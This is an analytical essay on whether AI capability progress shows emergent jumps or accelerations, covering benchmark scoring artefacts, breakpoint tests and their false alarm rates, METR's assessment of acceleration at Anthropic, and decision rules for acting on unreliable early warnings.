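Between the first row and the fourth, accuracy per token rises by only nine percentage points, but the share of perfect answers goes from almost nothing to a clear majority. On a test with 100 questions, a model in the first row would score zero about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the test scores would conclude that the ability was absent and then suddenly appeared.

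This calculation is at the centre of a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, defines these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. In one, models from the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues knew that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, but they doubted that it explained everything, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to produce a long answer without errors.

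In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, instead of marking each answer simply right or wrong. The sudden jump in scores became a smooth curve. With many more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a mark only if the model rated the right option above all the others, which also turns a gradual change in probability into a sudden change in score. They also made ordinary image-processing networks show "emergence" by choosing a strict enough score.

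If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a particular ability, nothing in the model loses stability before the jump, so there is no reason to expect critical slowing down. Evaluators can still get a simpler warning by giving partial credit and watching that score rise before the all-or-nothing score jumps. The all-or-nothing score is sometimes the relevant one for judging danger, because a computer program with one wrong token may not run at all, and a dangerous procedure may fail unless every step is right.

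The time horizon avoids part of this problem because it fixes the success rate and lets task length vary. In the last column of the table, each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length, so steady improvement looks steady, without a jump at 50 tokens. But converting human time to difficulty can introduce a different jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI models between two and 30 minutes of human time, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate and an analyst measured their horizons accurately, progress would seem to speed up as they crossed the two-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards.

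Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even when they used smooth scores. A developer could watch for such a value during training, but would first have to learn it from other models that had already passed it.

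In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to predict new abilities slightly further ahead. Extra training on a specific task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this point shifts with different amounts of extra training, then estimated how capable a model would need to be to show the ability without any. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the largest one they had used. The method can't predict unexpected abilities, because researchers need to know which ability to look for.

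Chance may also make the record uneven. Rosie Zhao and colleagues, in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained small networks many times with different random seeds. At some sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size, even though comparing a single run at each size could show a sudden jump. Developers usually train a frontier model only once, so they cannot tell from that run how likely a different outcome was.

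## Tests for a change in the pace of AI progress

The usual test for whether AI progress has sped up is to fit a line to the best scores over time, allow it one bend, and compare the slopes before and after. The date of the bend is called the breakpoint. This test doesn't require a resting state. It isn't strictly an early-warning signal, because the pace has to change before the slope can, but a quick test could still detect a faster pace in time to prepare for its effects. A change of pace is the only kind of AI threshold for which researchers have measured how often alarms are false.

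### Putting 179 models on one scale

The test needs a long record, which no single benchmark provides. Models often get nearly everything right within a year or two of a benchmark's release, while a benchmark hard enough for current models would have given every model of 2020 a score of zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining many benchmarks together. They assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, both on the same scale:

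expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took.

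The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The equation does not include release dates, so the steady rise comes from the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach in different units.

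A single capability score for each model is a simplification. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that uses images. If the mix of benchmarks shifted towards coding, Claude models would seem to improve faster than before.

### An alarm that often goes off when nothing has changed

To test whether they could detect a change of pace, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of AI progress. A typical history has 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks that get steadily harder, with each model taking a random quarter of them. In some histories, capability rises at a constant rate, and in others the rate suddenly doubles, quadruples or increases eightfold. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, choosing the date of the bend that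 fit best. The test raises an alarm if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a set level.

With a moderate amount of noise, the tests detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection time depended mostly on noise and hardly at all on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

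In histories with no acceleration, the alarm went off 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and how long a period the analyst observed.

The speed and the false alarms probably both come from reacting to slopes measured over only a few months, which are very uncertain. Suppose a frontier model comes out every month and typically lands 0.05 units above or below the trend, an example value from the study. A line through the first four models after a suspected break then has a standard error of about 0.27 units a year, half the normal pace. With four times the noise, the standard error is about twice the normal pace. The fit can also place the bend wherever the change in slope looks largest, which makes it more likely to mistake noise for an acceleration.

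Ho and colleagues call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Bayes' rule shows why an alarm needs that follow-up. The paper gives the time to detection but not a detection rate, so suppose the rate is 90% and one in ten of the periods an analyst checks contains a real doubling of pace. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 would contain a doubling, and 90 of those would set off the alarm, as would 342 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be correct.

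| False alarm rate | Alarm right, 10% base rate | Alarm right, 50% base rate | Doubling missed when there is no alarm, 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 87% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 63% | 2.4% |

At the average false alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by about 2.4, which is some evidence but not enough to convince a sceptic. The absence of an alarm is more informative if the detection rate is really as high as 90%. The rate may be lower, because if the alarm level is a ratio of two and the true ratio is exactly two, an unbiased estimate falls below the alarm level about half the time. Checking again every month would catch more real accelerations but also produce more false alarms.

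The base rate is the weakest number in the calculation, because frontier AI's one history contains perhaps one or two changes of pace.

### The bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues applied the test to real models and estimated a breakpoint in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and by 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. Their threshold for an alarm was a factor of two, so this result did not trigger one.

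A reader could count that as a miss, or as a correct result because an acceleration of 1.95 is not a doubling. The difference between 1.95 and 2 should not matter in practice. It would help to know how often a history with a steady pace produces a ratio of 1.95 by chance, but the published false alarm rates don't give that figure.

Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the ECI, also finds a break in the index in April 2024, when progress accelerated by 90%. In METR's time horizons, it finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both records show progress speeding up that year, but the breaks are six months apart and the acceleration in the ECI is more than twice as large.

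The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first ones in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Either the estimated date is imprecise, which would be normal for a fit of this kind, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

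### Eight curves and four metrics

Progress can speed up in ways other than a single bend in a line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves. One is a straight line, one is a line with an optional bend, and one consists of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five speed up smoothly. The most extreme of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

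Epoch AI fitted the curves to four metrics:

| Metric | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Questions from several maths benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No |

The analysts judged the eight curves by how well they predicted later scores. They fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured its errors over the next six months (a period chosen in advance), then added one more observation and repeated the process. They prepared each record in four ways, partly because a period with more releases can look like a period of faster progress. To test how stable the ranking was, they removed observations one at a time or in blocks and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

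On the three metrics that sped up, the two separate lines did best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as steeply. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. This matters for forecasting because two straight lines imply a new steady pace, while a hyperbola implies a pace that keeps increasing.

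Predicting unseen data is a better test than finding the best bend in data already collected, but the best-performing curve still benefits from hindsight. An analyst in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the data contained none. Epoch AI also notes that the division between reasoning models and other models isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results), and had models write out their reasoning, and the fit cannot separate the effects of these changes. Although removing observations tests whether the ranking is stable, Epoch AI reports no false alarm rate for the procedure as a whole.

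A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. On this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models. If frontier models were spaced three months apart, as in METR's data, that year would contain about four points, too few to measure the earlier slope well. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress on WeirdML tasks stayed steady, and very little evidence against a speed-up elsewhere.

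### METR's study of Anthropic

The most closely watched claim of an acceleration concerns Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in an Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. The review lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It drew on about 15 interviews and on data about benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

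The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It added that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

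The index can show that progress sped up but not why. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, some respondents put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. METR believed that other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

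Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers can examine the published index, but METR's judgement about causes depends more on evidence they can't see.

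The exact size of the acceleration has formal consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when both overall progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

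Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the speedup was a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

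Like the 1.95 of Ho and colleagues, the estimate is almost exactly at the threshold of two, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true ratio is above it. The interval excludes a ratio of one, so ordinary scatter around an unchanged trend is an unlikely explanation if METR's main analysis is sound, which the serious objections dispute.

### Moving the break by one model

An analyst who looks at the scores first can choose the breakpoint that gives the largest acceleration, just as one who knows when a lake collapsed can choose the clearest indicator. Ho and colleagues' 38% already includes the effect of this choice, because they estimated the breakpoint date separately in every simulated history, but an interval calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance leaves it out.

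In Anthropic's index, the estimated acceleration depended heavily on where the break was placed. In April 2026, soon after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave an acceleration of 1.86, while a break at the next model in the series, Opus 4.6, gave 4.28. Moving the break barely changed the slope before it, from 15.5 to 15.7 points a year. The slope after it rose from 28.8 to 67.4, because the later break left almost no other data to offset Mythos Preview.

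Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which suggested faster progress, but Anthropic had fitted that trend to just eight models. The next release, Opus 4.7, suggested otherwise, because Anthropic placed it about one point above the same trend, which was within the usual error.

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a fair response to this objection, because it shows readers the results under other choices. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, which helps because it suggests they were not looking for a large effect. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But the range reaches down to 1.1, so some reasonable analyses find almost no acceleration.

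### A jump or a faster pace

One outstanding model can raise a trend without changing its pace. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 13.6 points a year, a lead of 5.8 points over the old trend equals about five months of progress. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, perhaps because it belonged to a new, more capable model family, Anthropic would stay about five months ahead, whereas the lead would keep growing if the pace had doubled. A line with one bend cannot represent a jump, so fitting it to data that contain one produces a steeper slope instead.

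Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could support a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but argues that the scores METR had seen for unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a middle position, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and suspects that each pair are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the internal models add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

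The estimates for Anthropic's acceleration then look like this:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Break at Opus 4.5, data to April 2026 | 1.86 |
| Break at Opus 4.6, data to April 2026 | 4.28 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus a new slope | 1.63 |

All of them are above one, and most are below two.

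GPT-4 complicates the estimate of the 2024 break. Ho and colleagues' main analysis begins in 2023, so it has little more than a year of data before the breakpoint. GPT-4 came out near the start of that period, in March 2023, and was unusually strong. Eleven months later, Claude 3 Opus set a new record of 1.67, only 0.07 units higher. That is far slower than the fitted pre-break slope of 0.352 units a year, so much of that slope probably comes from weaker models released in the weeks before GPT-4. The pace before the break can look very slow or fairly fast depending on where the data start, and this changes the ratio between the paces before and after the break.

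The uncertainty in single scores is also large. Epoch AI's interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7 on the ECI. The best ECI score rose from about 127 to 154 between April 2024 and November 2025, so the interval is about as wide as a year's progress at that pace.

### How far the metrics are independent

Agreement between two metrics would be stronger evidence than a single alarm if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each metric had the 90% detection rate and 38% false alarm rate used above. With a 10% base rate, an alarm from both would be right 38% of the time if they erred independently. If they always erred together, it would be right 21% of the time, the same as an alarm from one.

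The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index are closer to the second case. They measure many of the same models, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI points out that all three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because a computer can check the answers. Even a real speed-up on all three could be limited to such tasks.

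Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside the companies looks very different from what benchmarks suggest. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with the lengths of tasks that OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The slower growth is more relevant here than the gap, because a constant ratio between the two measures would not change the doubling time, but the growth data cover only a few months.

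Developers might also have become better at preparing models for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies had publicised with ones they had not. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, or about two and a half months of progress, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about 2024 and 2025, but it cannot rule out the same problem in Anthropic's later scores, and METR said overfitting to benchmarks might have inflated its own estimate.

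Nguyen and Fithian also found an easy range in METR's tasks, between two and 30 minutes, that could make the time horizon appear to accelerate in 2024 even if progress did not. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.6 minutes in November 2023, and o3's was about two hours in April 2025, so the frontier crossed the easy range around the time of the supposed acceleration. The ECI does not use human times, so its break needs another explanation.

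Choosing which company to study can have the same effect as choosing a date. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is partly an artefact of a slow start.

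The result also depends on which index is used. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks that models do on their own, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index. It considers Anthropic's index better for detecting AI that speeds up AI research. That preference is reasonable, but the index with the most dramatic result also covers the work that Anthropic's models do best.

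A more interesting challenge comes from a comment that nostalgebraist (2024) added to a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, after METR's study. The frontier's 2024 acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no break that year but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and the frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice.

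On this view the acceleration at Anthropic is real, but AI assistance is not the main cause. METR thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, but attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. A training method that arrived late should lead to a faster but steady pace, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make the pace keep increasing. About a year of data after the break is not much for distinguishing between these two patterns.

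### The 2024 change in later data

The best reply to the objections about hindsight is that the 2024 acceleration lasted. An apparent acceleration produced by chance tends to fade as new models arrive. If one frontier model comes out each month and the noise stays the same, the standard error of the later slope falls from 0.27 units per year after three months of data to 0.04 after one year and 0.02 after two. The measured rise in slope, 0.34 units per year, would have been barely distinguishable from noise after three months, but noise of that kind could not plausibly explain it after two years.

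Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. They admit they picked the date to make the forecast look as bad as possible. Epoch AI's comparison is more convincing because it used many cut-off dates and data up to 2026, and still found that a single straight line predicted worse on three metrics. nostalgebraist, who doubts the usual account of the 2025 break, also finds that the frontier kept to its faster pace after 2024.

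The time horizon gives more qualified support. If the easy range had caused the whole acceleration, growth should have returned to the old pace once models passed that range. From GPT-4 in November 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon doubled about every 104 days. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, whose horizon was about 12 hours, it doubled about every 115 days. That is slightly slower, but still much faster than the seven months per doubling that METR originally measured. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and if that were its true horizon, the doubling time would be back at seven months.

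However long the faster pace lasts, the record before the break is short, so the size of the 2024 acceleration remains less certain than its existence. METR's time horizons help because they go back to 2019, and they also show slower growth in the earlier years, although only a few models represent that period. More data also can't remove an error that all the metrics share. Progress has been faster since 2024 on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still unclear whether the same is true of other work.

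It took many months of further releases to establish even that much. In the first three months after April 2024, when a warning would have been most useful, the data would not have been enough to distinguish the acceleration from the false alarms that Ho and colleagues found in their steady histories.

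## Getting more from little data, and deciding under an unreliable alarm

Waiting for more releases makes a test more reliable but leaves less time to act on a warning. Researchers with short records can instead observe many units at once, deliberately disturb the system, model its mechanism, or fix an alarm rule in advance and apply it as the data arrive. Each design replaces some of the missing data with an assumption. If the alarm is still unreliable, somebody has to decide whether to act on it.

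### Many units at one moment

Spatial early-warning signals use differences between places instead of changes over time. When recovery is slow, patches of vegetation in a drying landscape stay disturbed longer after each shock, so at any moment they differ more from one another. An ecologist can calculate the variance across hundreds of patches from a single photograph.

The difficulty is that places also differ permanently. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the expected variance across units is the sum of two parts:

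variance across units = variance of their resting levels + variance due to fluctuations

Only the second part can grow without limit as a threshold approaches. The first can shrink at the same time and hide it.

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) deal with this in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* by subtracting each unit's own average under early, safe conditions. They simulated epidemics, interacting species, gene regulation and a general two-state system on 40 networks. In eight of ten scenarios, the adjusted variance steepened significantly before the transition on at least 85% of the networks, and in the worst scenario it did so on 60%. One snapshot per condition worked better than 200 measurements of a single unit, and a random fifth of the units worked almost as well as all of them.

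All these simulations contained a transition, so they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. Masuda's theory suggests that false alarms can arise because subtracting the early average removes only the differences that existed at the start. If changing conditions then affect some units more than others, the variance rises even though nothing is losing stability. In a mildly reassuring field experiment, *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) detected the expected spatial signals before an algal bloom in a lake enriched with nutrients and saw no discernible change in an unenriched lake.

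More units do not always bring more information. According to Masuda, the fluctuations of all the units depend on one shared random quantity very close to a threshold. The variance across units is then proportional to the square of that quantity, and the standard deviation of this variance is √2 times its average, however many units there are. About half of all snapshots would show less than half the expected variance.

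The tempting equivalent for AI is to treat tasks as the units, since METR's version 1.1 has 228 of them. Suppose a model's result on a task departs from the trend for two reasons. One is something about the model as a whole, with standard deviation S, and the other is something about that model on that particular task, with standard deviation E. Averaged over m tasks, the variance of the departure is

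S² + E²/m

If S and E are equal, going from one task to 228 reduces the variance from 2S² to 1.004S², and adding more tasks cannot bring it below S². Hundreds of tasks are therefore enough to measure each model well. But a rise in variance or autocorrelation can only be seen across successive models, and 11 frontier models give only 11 values, however many tasks each one attempts.

Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem in their index. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight without adding any new data.

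Unlike patches of vegetation, tasks also don't get disturbed and then recover. Separate AI developers would be a closer match to separate lakes, but few companies train frontier models, and they quickly adopt each other's methods.

### Pushing the system and timing its return

An experimenter who can disturb a system doesn't have to wait for natural shocks. After a small push of size u₀, the remaining disturbance at time t is u₀e^(−αt), so the recovery rate is

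α = ln(u₀/u)/t

where u is what remains. If half the disturbance disappears in two weeks, α is 0.35 per week. If halving later takes eight weeks, α has fallen to 0.09.

A push can replace many passive observations. By the earlier formula, n ordinary observations estimate the lag-1 autocorrelation φ with a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). If a single push moves the system by k standard deviations of its natural fluctuations, and the system is measured one interval later, the standard error is √(1 − φ²)/k. A push of five standard deviations therefore gives about the same precision as 25 ordinary observations, and three such pushes give about the same precision as the 76-point window in the earlier example.

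The calculation assumes that the experimenter knows the resting level and that the push is small enough for recovery to stay exponential. The second assumption is hardest to meet near a threshold, where a push large enough to stand out from the noise might cause the collapse. The cyanobacteria experiment used this design successfully.

Researchers can't set back the AI frontier to measure how quickly it recovers, and a finished model can't recover from a disturbance because its weights are fixed. During training, however, a developer could add noise to a copy of the network's weights, continue training it and measure how long the loss takes to return to its previous path. Repeating this at successive checkpoints would show how the recovery rate changes over the training run. Recovery might slow before a new ability appears if the old state gradually loses stability. If the network instead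 escapes from a state that stays equally stable, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's account of grokking, the test would give no warning.

### Modelling the mechanism

Modeling the mechanism can make detection more sensitive, provided the equation is right, because it uses information that general indicators leave out. This is why the likelihood method of Boettiger and Hastings usually did better than rising variance. The Ditlevsens' method also relies on a model, and it gave collapse dates for systems that could not collapse because its equation did not fit them.

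For AI progress, Ho and colleagues offer a simple mechanism that separates computing power from everything else:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the amount of computation used to train it, k determines how much C rises with added computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units of capability.

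Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year. That is more than half of the total rise of 0.55, and it means the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

If AI begins to speed up AI research, b should rise faster even when computing power grows at its old rate. A test on b would therefore be more specific than a test on total capability, and possibly more sensitive. Doubling the growth rate of b would raise total progress from 0.55 to 0.85 units a year, a factor of about 1.5, which would not trigger an alarm set at a factor of two.

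The present estimates are so rough that a doubling of the annual gain at fixed computation could easily go unnoticed. Across the three Llama generations, that gain ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5 units. The equation also assumes that algorithmic improvements help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

### Alarm rules fixed in advance

Carpenter's experiment with bass did not show whether its warning came early enough to save the original food web. A later lake experiment tested that directly. According to the University of Virginia, a team led by Michael Pace gradually added nutrients to one lake, left a second alone and kept enriching a third. The team had set boundaries for the warning signs beforehand and stopped adding nutrients when the signs in the first lake crossed them. Algae there soon declined to levels similar to those in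 the untouched lake, while the third lake had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

One lake per treatment is too few to estimate error rates. But the researchers could not have adjusted the alarm level to fit the outcome, and they showed that acting on the alarm was possible.

An alarm level fixed in advance also has to allow for repeated checks. An analyst who runs 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. One solution is to track a likelihood ratio, the probability of all the data so far if a change has occurred divided by their probability if it has not. When nothing has changed, the chance that this ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most one in 20, however often the analyst checks.

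In the earlier case, one frontier model appears each month and typically lands 0.05 units from a trend that rises by 0.55 units a year. If the pace doubles on a known date, the ratio typically passes 20 with the third model. Since nobody knows the date in advance, the analyst has to start a new comparison every month. This makes a false alarm certain eventually, but the average wait for one is at least 20 models. Raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 120 extends the average wait to at least ten years, and a real doubling would still typically trigger the alarm at the third model.

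These figures are a best case because they are calculated as if the old trend, the new pace and the noise were known. Ho and colleagues had to estimate them from the scores, and their false alarms averaged 38%. The rule also can't distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. If one model raised the frontier by five months' worth of progress and the old pace then resumed, the ratio would typically pass 20 immediately.

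Bandara and colleagues tested a sequential alarm on their simulated networks, adding one new condition at a time. The alarm did about as well as a test on the complete record. Because every system tipped, the experiment cannot show how often repeated testing would raise a false alarm in one that did not.

### When an alarm should change a decision

Epoch AI suggests that detecting an acceleration early could give the world more time to respond. Whether anybody should respond depends on what the response costs as well as on how reliable the alarm is. If acting costs C and averts a loss L, and p is the chance that the threshold is real, acting is worthwhile on average when

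p > C/L

In the earlier example, with a 10% base rate, an assumed detection rate of 90% and the 38% false alarm rate, the chance of a real acceleration is about 21% after an alarm and 2% without one. The alarm therefore affects the choice only if C/L lies between 2% and 21%. If C/L is lower, acting makes sense even without an alarm, and if it is higher, an alarm is not enough to justify acting.

The table compares three policies over 1,000 periods, of which 100 contain a real acceleration. Costs include the cost of responding and losses not averted, in multiples of L.

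| Cost of acting, C/L | Never act | Always act | Act only on alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 2% | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 96 |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 226 |

When C/L is 10%, following the alarm nearly halves the total cost, even though about four in five alarms are false. Following it saves very little near either end of the C/L range.

The range depends on the base rate. If half of all periods contained an acceleration, it would run from about 14% to 70%, and if only 1% did, from about 0.2% to 2.3%. People who disagree about the base rate can therefore reasonably respond differently to the same alarm.

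An inexpensive investigation after each alarm makes an unreliable alarm more useful. Suppose the investigation confirms 80% of correct alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. If its errors are unrelated to those of the alarm, it would confirm 72 of the 90 correct alarms and about 34 of the 342 false ones, so a confirmed alarm would be right 68% of the time. That could justify a response costing up to two thirds of the loss. The investigation would also take time and miss 18 real accelerations, so this approach works best for losses that build up slowly.

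### The cost of false alarms to trust

The simple rule includes the burden of responding to a false alarm but leaves out its effect on how people respond to the next warning. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* opens with a false alarm in Carnation, Washington, in 2020, when a dam siren led a resident to prepare for a flood. People who have experienced such an alarm may respond more slowly to a real one.

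If each false alarm does further damage D, the chance of a real threshold has to exceed

(C + D)/(L + D)

If C is 10% of L, a 21% chance still justifies acting on the alarm as long as D is below about 14% of L. Above that, ignoring the alarm is better. Nobody has measured D for AI warnings.

Including a probability in a warning can reduce the damage from false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn studied responses to bad-weather warnings, and Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow a warning if it included a probability. People who are told there is a 21% chance of an acceleration can also expect that most such warnings will not be followed by one.

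But fear of false alarms can produce too few warnings. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. A warner who is wrong may lose their reputation, while the benefits of a correct warning go mostly to other people, so the warner's own C/L can be much higher than society's.

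### Safeguards adopted under uncertainty

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards are meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing its weights. Anthropic's policy at the time required them both for a model that had reached a danger level and for one the company could not yet show was far enough below it.

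In the decision rule, this treats C/L as low. Anthropic described the extra computing cost as moderate and accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests. It could also remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Preparation had started before this model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but that the company expected later models might. Starting early matters when a safeguard takes months to build, because an alarm that arrives with the dangerous model would come too late.

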